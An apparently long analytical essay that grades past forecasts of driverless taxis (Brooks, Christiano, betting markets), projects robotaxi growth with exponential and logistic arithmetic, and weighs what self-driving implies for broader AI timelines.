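In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks judged that his predictions, which cover robots and spaceflight as well as cars, "held up pretty well" but that he was "a little too optimistic." On cars, he was too optimistic about changes to cities and roads. He thought freeways might get special lanes for driverless cars from 2021 and cars might park themselves in garages without people from 2023, but neither has happened. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that these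 things would take a while, when nobody was working on them.

His clearest error about the taxis themselves was being too pessimistic. He expected it to take at least 14 years to get a service where riders could freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, but by his own account San Francisco had one that "looks and feels like this" after seven.

### Does remote assistance disqualify a taxi?

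Brooks does not accept that he was wrong about San Francisco. Brooks (2025) introduced a new mark, "hemming and hawing," for achievements that look like what he predicted but rely on human help that the companies don't disclose. In his view, everyone in 2018 took "self-driving car" to mean one that needed no further human input.

A reader in calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another reader replied that a disengagement means the car has gone back to manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice.

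By January 2019, before Waymo succeeded, Brooks had written that a driverless taxi must have no human driver aboard "or even operating it remotely." But Waymo's remote staff only give advice, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) puts cars that get this kind of help at Level 4, so Brooks is wrong to say that Waymo's arrangement falls short of that level.

Brooks has also probably overestimated how often Waymo's cars need help. In 2025 he cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and in 2026 he wrote "every few miles." According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time that February, while its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week. That is about 24,000 miles driven each hour, or 340 per worker. If the cars needed help every one to two miles, each worker would have to handle a request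 every 11 to 21 seconds. This might be possible if nearly all the requests needed only a single click, but not if they needed the kind of advice Brooks describes, such as telling a car to go around a parked truck.

Human Progress (2026) uses the same staffing figures to argue that Waymo's cars are not "just remote-controlled cars." It adds that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. Waymo has one for every 43, though some of those cars are parked at any given time. Brooks's worry that paying for remote help will cancel out the savings from removing the driver therefore looks weak for Waymo, unless cleaning, towing and other on-site work cost far more than the remote staff.

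His complaint about secrecy is much stronger. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that the office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. California's figures cover only cars that have stopped. Markey's report also found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, which is remote operation even by SAE's definition.

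Two other defenses of the 2032 date have more support in what Brooks wrote in 2018. First, his prediction specified "arbitrary" drop-off points, and he complains that Waymo often leaves him some distance from his house. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a recent ride that ended somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. Second, he wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, and nobody outside Alphabet knows whether Waymo's San Francisco service makes money.

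In July 2026 Brooks agreed to count cars with remote assistance toward the 50-city prediction, which was generous because it made that prediction harder to get right. Under the same rule, he would have to mark the 2032 prediction as too pessimistic, unless he relied on the drop-off points or on profit.

### Carmack against Atwood

Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, has a $10,000 bet with the programmer John Carmack. Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in any of the ten most populous US cities by 1 January 2030. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. Freethink's *Oculus exec bets $10,000 we'll have fully autonomous cars by 2030* describes Carmack as consulting chief technology officer at the virtual-reality company Oculus.

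The bet is still open, with a little over three years left. Waymo already operates in at least six of the ten largest cities, including Los Angeles, Houston and Phoenix, but only at Level 4. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines Level 5 as performing "all driving tasks under all conditions" apart from natural disasters and emergencies. Under SAE's scheme, a taxi that could go anywhere in Los Angeles but not beyond it would still be Level 4. Carmack could therefore lose even if most of the city's taxis were driverless by the deadline.

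The terms also require "zero human attention or interaction" during the journey but leave unclear whether this applies only to the passenger, so the two men could repeat Brooks's argument about remote assistance. Atwood is the clear favorite. If he wins, it will show that driverless cars still have limits, which is a much weaker claim than that they are rare.

### Litman's long view

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organization, has published forecasts of autonomous vehicles for transport planners since 2013. Mobility Lab covered an early edition in *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015).

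Whether that headline was right depends on what "ready" means. Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix less than six years after the article appeared, so the date was about 40 years too late if "ready" means that passengers can ride in a car with no driver. If it means that driverless cars can do all the driving that people do now, 2060 may turn out to be about right, or even too early. Litman is still revising his forecasts, most recently in the April 2026 edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*.

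### What the betting markets expected

Brooks and Christiano graded their own forecasts, whereas traders on a betting market agree to the terms in advance and someone else does the grading. Traders on two such markets correctly doubted Tesla's plans for the summer of 2025.

People bet real money on Polymarket on whether Tesla would launch its robotaxi service to the public by the end of June. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin that month, but only people it had invited, and the bet's terms required the service to be open to any resident of the city. According to Fortune (2025), the market's probability had fallen to 2% by the final day. One account, which had bought 420,000 "yes" shares at about 12 cents each, was about to lose roughly $50,000.

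The other question, *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?*, had easier terms. Tesla needed to serve only ten members of the public, and it could use a waiting list if anyone could join. Before the launch, traders gave Tesla a 14% chance of meeting these terms. Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin cars until January 2026, so it missed the August deadline by about five months.

Both markets covered one company over a few months, and its chief executive had a long history of missed dates. The markets' success is weak evidence that traders could forecast the number of rides or cities several years ahead.

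### Sceptics who were too slow

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) said sceptics had been "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The column judged the whole technology by the failure of one company, Cruise, whose cars were the only ones California had ordered off. Waymo continued to operate, and its paid rides rose about ninefold between May 2024 and the end of 2025.

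By 2025 doubt had become the conventional view. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) said that past timelines had tended to be "overly optimistic" and predicted that large-scale use would take longer than most people had expected. It summarized the previous decade fairly and may prove right about scale, but it appeared during Waymo's fastest expansion.

Brooks was slow to see Tesla's progress. In March 2025 he predicted that Waymo and Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeeded in the United States and that "no one else matters." In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. By December Tesla had registered more than a thousand of those taxis, and its driverless service was far larger than Zoox's.

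In July 2026 Brooks was still writing that all of Tesla's robotaxis had a human driver on board or in a car following behind, although Tesla had been running some cars without monitors since January. His prediction about who will matter runs until 2036, so it could still come true if Tesla fails by then, but it has looked worse over its first two years. Brooks had been right for years to discount Musk's promises, as Musk missed one date after another, and that habit seems to have led him to dismiss cars that were already on the road.

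### Dates and quantities

Sceptics predicted dates better than optimists did, though by less than their reputation suggests. Brooks's date for a flexible city taxi service was about eight years too late, while Sergey Brin's date for when people could try a self-driving car was only three years too early. But Brooks was right about the ten cities and is almost certainly right about the 50, and none of the best-known dated predictions by optimists came true on time.

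Christiano's 2023 forecast was the most accurate, but it had the shortest horizon. By then he could see working services in San Francisco and Phoenix, and could estimate how long companies would take to repeat them. In 2016, when he was forecasting seven years ahead and had no such service to observe, he made the same kind of mistake as the carmakers, though a smaller one.

The two sides also forecast different things. Musk's million robotaxis and Lyft's billion annual rides were measurable claims about scale, and both were too high by a factor of more than 50. The sceptics mostly predicted when services would first arrive and in how many cities. Brooks has written that new hardware takes decades to spread and that technologies take more than 50 years to reshape an economy, but he has not predicted how many rides or cars there will be by a given date, so nobody can grade those statements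 yet.

A correct forecast about the number of cities can be a poor guide to the scale of deployment. Waymo roughly tripled its cities between December 2025 and October 2026, while its weekly rides rose by perhaps 40%. Christiano's median would have been equally accurate whether each new city had received ten cars or a thousand.

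## How long would replacing human drivers take at present growth rates?

If US robotaxi rides kept growing at their latest estimated pace, about 63% a year, they would make up half of all US car trips in about 18 years. Reaching half would take about five years if rides grew fivefold every year, as Waymo's did from 2024 to 2025, and about 21 years if they grew 50% a year. These estimates differ only in the assumed growth rate.

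### How much driving there is

Americans make 91% of their trips by motor vehicle, mostly in private cars, vans and pickups, according to FHWA's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). The number of trips is harder to establish. The federal travel survey counted fewer trips in 2022 than before, but Streetsblog USA's *Alleged Decline In Transportation Trips Is The Result Of Bad Data Analysis* (2024) attributes the drop to a switch to a less reliable survey method. AAA (2023), the motoring organization, estimated from its own survey that Americans made 227 billion driving trips in 2022, or about 4.4 billion a week.

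Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, uses a lower figure. In a 2025 interview, Masters of Scale's *Lyft’s bold plan to overtake Uber in the race for rideshare’s future*, he put private car rides at 160 billion a year and ride-hailing at "maybe 3 billion." The ride-hailing figure may be a little high, because he also said that Lyft provided about 800 million rides a year and had 31% of the market, which makes the whole market about 2.6 billion. Lyft (2026) has since reported 945.5 million rides for 2025, but that total isn't limited to the United States.

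Vehicles in the United States, including trucks, traveled 3,324 billion miles in 2025, according to the federal government's *Traffic Volume Trends*. No comparable count exists for the world, but Human Progress estimates about 20 billion rides a week. That estimate assumes that each of the world's 1.4 billion cars makes 1.9 trips a day, as American vehicles do, and adds an allowance for commercial trips.

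| Market | Size per week | Driverless share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ride-hailing trips | 58 million | 1.2% |
| US car trips | 4.4 billion | 0.016% |
| US vehicle miles | 64 billion | 0.007% |
| Car trips worldwide | 20 billion | at least 0.005% |

The American trip shares use the earlier estimate of about 715,000 weekly rides for Waymo and Tesla combined. The mileage share combines Waymo's average for spring 2026 with Tesla's best week in October and includes empty miles. The worldwide share adds 250,000 weekly rides from Baidu's Apollo Go, a year-old figure.

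Robotaxis therefore have a noticeable share of ride-hailing but almost none of driving overall. Even if they took over every ride-hailing trip in the country, they would provide only about 1.3% of car trips. To replace human drivers, they would have to get nearly all of their growth from people who now drive themselves.

### Extending the growth

Human Progress assumes that Waymo will reach its target of a million rides a week at the end of 2026, then projects growth from there at two rates. If rides grow fivefold every year, they reach 5 million a week at the end of 2027, 125 million at the end of 2029 and about 3 billion at the end of 2031. Most car rides in the world would be driverless a year or two after that. If rides only double every year, adoption reaches the steep part of the curve by the late 2030s.

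The arithmetic is right, and missing the million-ride target would barely change the projected dates. If Waymo ends 2026 at 700,000 rides a week, every later date slips by less than three months with fivefold annual growth and by about six months with annual doubling.

A logistic curve gives slightly later dates, because growth slows as the share rises. If the ceiling is the whole market, the time until robotaxis have half of it is

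time to half = ln((1 − s)/s) / r

where s is the present share and r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor: 1.61 for fivefold growth, 0.69 for doubling and 0.41 for growth of 50%. In March 2026 Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides were 0.0025% of the world's car rides, so s was 0.000025 and the top of the fraction was 10.6. Half of the market is then about 7 years away at fivefold growth, 15 at doubling and 26 at 50% a year. Compared with a pure exponential, the logistic curve reaches half one doubling time later.

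The table applies the formula to all four markets. The American rows start from the shares above, and the worldwide row starts from Waymo's 500,000 rides. The 63% column uses Waymo's estimated growth rate from March to September 2026.

| Years until half of | Fivefold a year | Doubling every year | 63% a year | 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ride-hailing trips | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
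| US car trips | 5 | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| US vehicle miles | 6 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Car trips worldwide | 7 | 15 | 22 | 26 |

The size of the market has surprisingly little effect on how long replacement would take. The world has about 350 times as many car trips as the United States has ride-hailing trips, but if driverless trips double every year, this adds only nine years. Using Risher's figure of 160 billion American car trips instead of AAA's 227 billion would bring the halfway date forward by six months. Counting the Chinese services would roughly double the worldwide starting figure and bring the worldwide date forward by one doubling time.

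The growth rate matters far more, since each wait in the last column is four times as long as the one in the first. Someone who assumes fivefold growth will conclude that children born today won't need to learn to drive, while someone who assumes 50% will conclude that most of today's drivers can keep driving until they retire. Waymo has grown at or near both rates within the past two and a half years.

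### Why no rate is likely to last

Going from 715,000 rides a week to half of US car trips would take nearly 12 doublings. Waymo has managed six since 2023, and the time per doubling has risen from about five months to 11 and then to an estimated 17. In the formula, growth slows only as adoption nears its ceiling, but Waymo's growth slowed when it had barely 1% of American ride-hailing.

If doubling times instead kept lengthening by six months each time, with the next doubling taking 17 months and the one after that 23, self-driving cars would take almost 50 years to reach half of US car trips. This extrapolation rests on three doubling times, so it is no more trustworthy than the others, but it fits the recent record at least as well as a constant growth rate does.

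Growth could also speed up. According to Human Progress, Waymo's slowdown is due to a shortage of vehicles, and fivefold growth could return. Waymo's reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would raise rides roughly four- or fivefold in 15 months. One company can grow that fast from a small base if it has the money and a willing manufacturer, but repeating it year after year would be much harder.

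On the Human Progress path, weekly rides rise from 625 million at the end of 2030 to about 3.1 billion at the end of 2031. At 23 rides per car per day, roughly what Waymo achieves now, operators would have to add 15 or 16 million robotaxis in 2031 and more than twice as many in 2032. Americans registered just over 16 million new vehicles of all kinds in 2024.

Most customers would also have to be people who now drive themselves, and Waymo's fares are still many times what another trip in a paid-off car costs. Risher expects driverless cars to cost perhaps 20% less per mile to operate than ride-hailing does now (*CEO David Risher's annual letter to shareholders*, 2026). That saving could win over many Uber passengers, but few people would give up their cars for it.

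The growth rate in the taxi market is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once that market is full. Robotaxis could take most American ride-hailing within a decade and then stall at about 1% of car trips, unless fares fall a lot by then.

### How many robotaxis would it take?

Dividing half of America's daily driving trips by 23 rides per car per day gives about 14 million robotaxis. This estimate is too low because the average driving trip in AAA's survey is about 12 miles long, while the average Waymo ride in California is about four miles.

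A calculation based on miles gives a much larger number. A Waymo car drives about 53,000 miles a year. Hubbard's figures for California show that 41% of miles were driven without a rider in the spring of 2026, before that share rose in the summer. At that rate, each car carries riders for about 31,000 miles a year. AAA estimates that Americans drive 2.8 trillion miles a year, so covering half of those miles would take about 45 million robotaxis. The number needed is probably between the two figures, since longer trips use faster roads and each car could cover more miles in a day.

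Robotaxis also wear out quickly. Risher expects one to last about 300,000 miles, or three years of heavy use. If robotaxis did half of America's driving and 41% of their miles were empty, they would cover about 2.4 trillion miles and wear out about 8 million cars a year. That is half the number of new vehicles Americans register each year, so the car industry could supply the replacements, particularly if people bought fewer cars for themselves.

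Factory capacity limits the speed of the change more than its eventual size. At 8 million robotaxis a year, building the first 45 million would take nearly six years, and production would first have to grow to that level. Current plans are tiny by comparison. Waymo hopes to add 12,000 robotaxis in 2027, and Fortune reported in January 2026 that Uber and the software company Waabi planned to deploy 25,000. Carmakers could convert existing production lines, but they would want to see reliable demand for robotaxis first.

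### Replacing the cars people own

The calculation changes if people keep owning cars and those cars become driverless. The United States had 289 million cars and light trucks in 2024, and their average age was 12.8 years (S&P Global Mobility, *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025*, 2025). Owners scrap about 4.5% of them, or 13 million, each year.

Suppose every new vehicle sold from tomorrow were driverless. With 16 million vehicles sold and 13 million scrapped each year, driverless vehicles would make up half of the fleet in about ten years, and the last of today's vehicles would be scrapped in about 22. Driverless vehicles would account for half of all miles driven somewhat sooner, because people drive new cars more than old ones. Replacing half of the fleet would therefore take at least about ten years, unless owners scrapped working cars early.

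New features take years to reach every new car. If driverless cars went on sale to the public in 2030 and their share of sales rose steadily to 100% in 2045, they would make up half of the fleet in about 2050. Those fifteen years would be quick, since stability control took about as long even though it was cheap and regulators eventually made it compulsory.

Private buyers are still far from having driverless cars. Carmakers mostly sell them supervised driver assistance, and Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars at the end of 2025. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) describes Level 3 as only just emerging in Europe. A Level 3 car still needs someone ready to take over, so it can't collect a child from school by itself or drive a drunk owner home while they sleep.

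Risher expects self-driving to eventually be as standard in cars as a radio. He said that could be seven, 15 or 20 years away, "who knows?" Counting from 2025, that means 2032, 2040 or 2045. If every new car were driverless from one of those dates, half the fleet would be driverless within ten years, by 2042, 2050 or 2055.

### What taxis can and can't speed up

Robotaxis could replace human driving faster than the car fleet turns over. A private car makes about two trips a day and a Waymo makes 23, so each new robotaxi can take over the trips of about 11 private cars, or the mileage of about three. A family that starts using robotaxis for most of its trips reduces human driving immediately, even if it keeps its old car for another decade.

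Some robotaxi rides are new trips, though, which raise the driverless share without replacing any human driving. Early Waymo users in YipitData's panel took more rides in total after they started using Waymo.

Risher argues that robotaxis can't replace human drivers even within ride-hailing, because demand at 5 p.m. can be more than 20 times demand at 2 a.m. He sees "no credible scenario" in which anyone builds enough robotaxis to come close to meeting the peak. His company, Lyft, has an interest in this argument because it plans to sell both human-driven and driverless rides, but a robotaxi that works only at rush hour would still have to pay for itself with a few rides a day. Private cars can meet peak demand because their owners accept leaving them parked about 96% of the time.

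Peak demand is a stronger reason to doubt that self-driving cars will replace all human drivers than to doubt that they will replace most of them. If a city wants 100 rides an hour for four hours a day, 50 an hour for 12 hours and five an hour overnight, a fleet that can provide 50 rides an hour meets only half of peak demand but carries 81% of the day's rides. Human drivers would keep the remaining fifth, all at peak times, which might suit people who want to drive for a few hours a day but would support few full-time jobs.

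Rural trips are another gap. In June 2026, 32% of American vehicle miles were on rural roads, according to *Traffic Volume Trends*. Some of those miles were on highways between cities, which robotaxis might eventually serve. On most of the rest, a taxi would have to drive a long way empty between passengers, so a private driverless car would make more sense.

If robotaxis never served rural roads, they could cover at most about 68% of vehicle miles, but with annual doubling, they would reach half of all miles less than a year later than the table shows.

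### Formal forecasts

Researchers who forecast the spread of automated cars have the same trouble choosing a growth rate. Duboz and colleagues used the Bass model to project sales of new passenger cars in the European Union and Britain up to 2050. They had no adoption data to estimate the model's coefficients, so they assumed values for them.

The researchers set the coefficient of innovation, p, at 0.002 for every level of automation, based on studies of earlier car technologies. They adjusted the coefficient of imitation, q, until the curves passed through values from other forecasts, such as 8% of new cars at Level 3 in 2030. They based the ceiling on projected car sales. They then interviewed seven experts and adjusted the results. Five thought that Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, so the researchers moved its arrival in the middle scenario from 2040 to 2045.

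| Scenario | Level 4 reaches 1% of new cars | Level 5 reaches 1% of new cars | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 2040 | Not by 2050 | Little investment, inconsistent laws, low trust |
| Middle | 2035 | 2045 | Steady investment, with laws that keep pace |
| Fast | 2030 | 2035 | Heavy investment, subsidies and supportive laws |

The dates in this table are inputs to the model, which projects how adoption grows after them. In the middle scenario, q for Level 4 is 0.335 and the ceiling is 111 million cars. Run in yearly steps, the formula gives about 46 million Level 4 cars by the end of 2050, when people would still be driving most European cars. Those 46 million would equal roughly a fifth of all the new cars Europeans would buy from 2035 onward.

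The paper lists q as 0.04 for the fast scenario. This must be a misprint, probably for 0.4, because 0.04 would make the fast scenario much slower than the slow one, where q is 0.26.

The study's main result is that the extra hardware and software would add about €1.5 trillion in value from 2020 to 2050 in the middle scenario, €950 billion in the slow one and €2.6 trillion in the fast one. These totals cover all levels of automation, including driver assistance, so they are weak evidence about driverless cars in particular.

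Duboz and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps its coefficients constant and leaves out subsidies, competition and changes in the law. It also treats Europe as a single market, although France and Germany were the only EU countries where automated cars could legally provide transport services. El Zarwi and colleagues had similarly criticized Bass models for ignoring where a service is available. In their model of a car-sharing scheme, putting a new station outside a large technology firm attracted the most new members, an effect that a single national curve can't represent.

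A larger limitation for robotaxis is that the European study counts cars by their level of automation when sold, so a robotaxi that gives 23 rides a day counts the same as a private car that makes two trips. The study may be right that Level 4 will be rare among new cars in 2035, but that is weak evidence of how many trips will be driverless by then.

Other forecasts of car sales vary just as widely. Duboz and colleagues cite a 2023 McKinsey forecast in which Level 4 cars make up about 10% of sales in 2030 and 40% in 2035 if development accelerates. In McKinsey's delayed case, Level 4 highway driving becomes available only in 2035.

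The bank JPMorgan has a narrower forecast: Waymo will have 7% of the American ride-hailing market by 2030. Its analysts added that this "could still be conservative," according to Sherwood News. In today's market, 7% is about 4 million rides a week. Waymo gave an estimated 640,000 a week in September 2026, so it would have to grow by about 54% a year to reach 4 million by the end of 2030. If the market itself grew 10% a year, Waymo would have to grow by about 70% a year to reach a 7% share. Its latest growth rate is between those two figures.

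JPMorgan's forecast could therefore come true without a return to fivefold growth or a change in who takes taxis. If Waymo also reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars, it could have 4–5% of today's market by the end of 2027, and 7% in 2030 would indeed look conservative. Those 4 million weekly rides would be a little under 0.1% of American car trips.

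## Can the claim of an early S-curve be tested, and what do AI forecasters infer from it?

JPMorgan's forecast can be checked in 2030 because it names a market, a share and a date. Most people who call deployment slow or early make less specific claims. Their disagreement also matters outside transport, because self-driving cars have become a standard example in debates about how soon AI could do most human work.

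### The case for "slow"

Sceptics often quote Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI side of Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a Google car had driven him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014, and that at the time he had thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, he said it was "not even near done."

He explains the delay as a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, his team achieved two or three nines in five years. A car needs many nines because a failure can kill someone, so an impressive demonstration is weak evidence that a product is near.

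How many nines a service has depends on what counts as a failure. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about one 4.25-mile ride in 350,000 would involve an injury crash. That means 99.9997% of rides (five nines) would avoid one, compared with 99.998% for human drivers. But in California, remote staff help stopped cars about four times per hundred rides, so Waymo probably has only one nine for completing rides without that help.

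Karpathy also called deployments "pretty minimal." He thinks Waymo has few cars because they aren't profitable, and he suspects that the person in the driver's seat has only moved somewhere passengers can't see. He admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo, and its ratio of one remote worker to about 43 cars suggests that it has eliminated most of the driver's labor. By Karpathy's demanding but clear benchmark, self-driving will be done when people no longer need to get a driver's license.

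Some sceptics who cite him go further. One argued online in late 2025 that deployment was roughly where it had been five or even ten years before. The ride counts contradict this. Ten years earlier Google had test cars and no taxi service, and five years earlier Waymo had only just opened to the public around Phoenix. Its paid rides rose about 45-fold between 2023 and December 2025.

The sceptic defended the claim by counting vehicles. Waymo had about 600 in 2020 and 2,000 in 2025, so its share of all American vehicles rose only from 0.0002% to 0.0007%. The arithmetic is right, but by this standard deployment would stay "at the same level" after almost any growth. Even the 20,000 cars Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2027 would be only 0.007% of American vehicles.

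### The case for "early"

Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped*, written before Waymo opened in Austin, starts from the same disappointment. After the hype of the 2010s, most people had come to feel that self-driving cars would always be ten years away. Yet driverless taxis were already taking passengers from downtown Phoenix to the airport. The article concludes that the technology had gone from overhyped to underhyped, and that the main remaining problems were economic and regulatory.

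Waymo had to pay for detailed mapping before earning anything in a new area, and it needed permission to operate, so it couldn't simply pick the most lucrative cities. Without freeways, its taxis were often slower than an Uber. Slow Boring expected freeway access to attract people who wanted a practical ride instead of a novelty, and the dip in California's trips after Waymo stopped using freeways in 2026 supports that. The newsletter also said that no technical problem kept driverless cars off freeways, which now looks too optimistic because Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes and its first fix failed.

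In *Waymo is growing exponentially*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) similarly thought that Waymo's remaining challenges were increasingly about economics and logistics. Waymo's weekly rides had just doubled in three months when he wrote.

The argument that deployment is early also requires a high ceiling on adoption. Human Progress offers a reason to expect one, predicting that cheap driverless trips will create new demand, for example from home kitchens that could sell takeout if delivery cost almost nothing. Driverless vehicles might then make more trips than people make by car today. The essay doesn't estimate how cheap a trip would have to be.

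The same essay describes a General Motors exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair that showed driverless cars on the highways of 1960. According to the essay, the company was 66 years too early. Anyone who called driverless cars "early" during those decades would have been right in the end, but the claim would not have helped someone decide in 1965 whether to learn to drive.

### What would count against each claim

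The claim that self-driving cars are early on an S-curve can't be refuted unless it comes with a date. The claim that deployment is slow compared with what executives promised in 2016 can no longer be refuted, because the promised dates have passed. Testing either view requires a prediction, and people on both sides have made a few.

| Claim | What would prove it wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Driverless cars won't be 1% of US vehicles by late 2030 (the online sceptic) | About 2.9 million driverless cars by then |
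| Waymo will shut down before it has deployed 82,000 cars (the same sceptic) | Waymo's 82,000th car |
| Waymo will have 7% of US ride-hailing by 2030 (JPMorgan) | A smaller share |
| Driving has one or two decades left as an ordinary part of life (Human Progress) | Most people still driving themselves in 2046 |

The first prediction is very safe. Each robotaxi gives so many rides that about 270,000 of them could provide 1% of American car trips, and the sceptic would still be right about vehicles. The last prediction is bold, but it can't be checked until 2046, which is too late to be useful.

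Defining "early" would make an interim test possible. Suppose it means that robotaxis will provide a tenth of US car trips by the end of 2040. That is about 440 million rides a week, more than 600 times the present number, so rides would have to grow by an average of 58% a year. At that rate, they would reach about 1.8 million a week at the end of 2028 and 4.5 million at the end of 2030. If they reached only 2 million by the end of 2030, they would have to grow by about 71% a year over the following decade. Missing a checkpoint would make the claim harder to believe, though it would not refute it.

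The robotaxi share of all car trips is a poor test for now. Even if rides grew fivefold every year, people would still be driving 99.6% of car trips at the end of 2028, so both camps expect a tiny number. Cities where robotaxis are well established should provide better evidence. Any of these would count against "early":

- Rides in San Francisco stay flat for two years although Waymo has spare cars and can use the freeways.
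- Waymo gets its 20,000 cars, and each gives far fewer rides than the 18 to 23 a day of 2026.
- Newer cities level off at much lower use per resident than San Francisco.
- Fares fall close to the cost of running a private car, and households keep as many cars as before.

San Francisco's ride count would be the most informative figure. If California's regulators made Waymo publish it, the count would do more to settle whether deployment is slow or early on an S-curve than further national milestones would.

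The claim that deployment is slow could also be disproved by comparing deployment with that of another technology. For example, robotaxis would catch up with the pace of electric car adoption if they provided 1% of US car trips by about 2031.

### From cars to AI in general

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. The online sceptic uses self-driving to argue for long timelines, because if such an AI were only a few years away, AI should already be able to drive, which most adults learn to do. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world*, similarly took Waymo's recall over construction zones as a sign that AI would plateau in the physical world, but one company's software defect is very weak evidence for that.

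In January 2025, Lee (2025) wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in self-driving in 2018. He was drawing partly on his own experience, since he had believed that large-scale commercial service was close when Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans that year. Five months earlier, he had described Waymo's growth as exponential. The two views are compatible because an industry can grow fast after falling short of early expectations.

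Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed version of the argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their reasoning in four steps: someone invents a method, someone turns it into a product, people start using the product, and then organizations and laws change to suit it. Inventors also learn from use, so slow adoption slows the technology's development.

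Self-driving is one of their main examples. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. But that loop had to run on real roads and took more than two decades.

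Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever mistakes are dangerous. They cite software meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI ceasing to improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They also decline to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and they accept that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological." This leaves it open to the same objection as calling self-driving deployment "early" without giving dates, which is that the claim is hard to test. They do make some predictions that could fail, such as that AI won't meaningfully beat trained human forecasters at predicting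 elections.

### Is driving a good guide to other work?

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis in ten cities, thinks people generalize too much from self-driving cars. Driving depends unusually heavily on reliability, even for humans. Most of it is easy, but a driver has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Drivers make a long series of snap decisions that they can't take back, whereas a software engineer can test code and think it over before anyone uses it.

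Karpathy disagreed about software, which he expected to need its own march of nines because a bug in a serious product can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that self-driving engineers had spent years on basic perception and common sense, and that newer AI models already have both. Putting AI into a new job might then be more like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models generalize that well.

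Waymo also doubts it, at least for cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in August 2026 that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an interest in saying so, because a shortcut would let newer rivals catch up.

Patel's other objection was about cost. Serving one more AI user takes some computing, while serving more robotaxi passengers takes more cars. Karpathy fully agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world."

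METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated how quickly AI was improving at several kinds of task. In software, mathematics and science questions, the length of task that AI could complete half the time was doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's driver assistance, the doubling time was about 20 months. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes seven to 20 months in the first group and five and a half years in driving, which is even longer than Karpathy remembers each nine taking.

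METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, warns that these estimates are noisy. It also measured driving differently from the rest, and succeeding at a task half the time is far from doing it reliably. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that progress in driving is a poor guide to the speed of progress in software.

Later developments in coding support Christiano. In the October 2025 interview that made the march of nines famous, Karpathy also dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that by that December he was leaving about 80% of his programming to them, up from 20% a month earlier. Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since," and that the change had not been gradual (quoted in Willison, 2026).

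Chatbots had already spread far faster than robotaxis. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and argues that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies. By May 2026, 62% of Americans surveyed said they used generative AI at work or at home, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

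Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion." Millions of people can get access to a tool quickly, but they may not use it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Companies have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter of 2025–26, only 18% of American firms used AI in any part of their business, and 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer.

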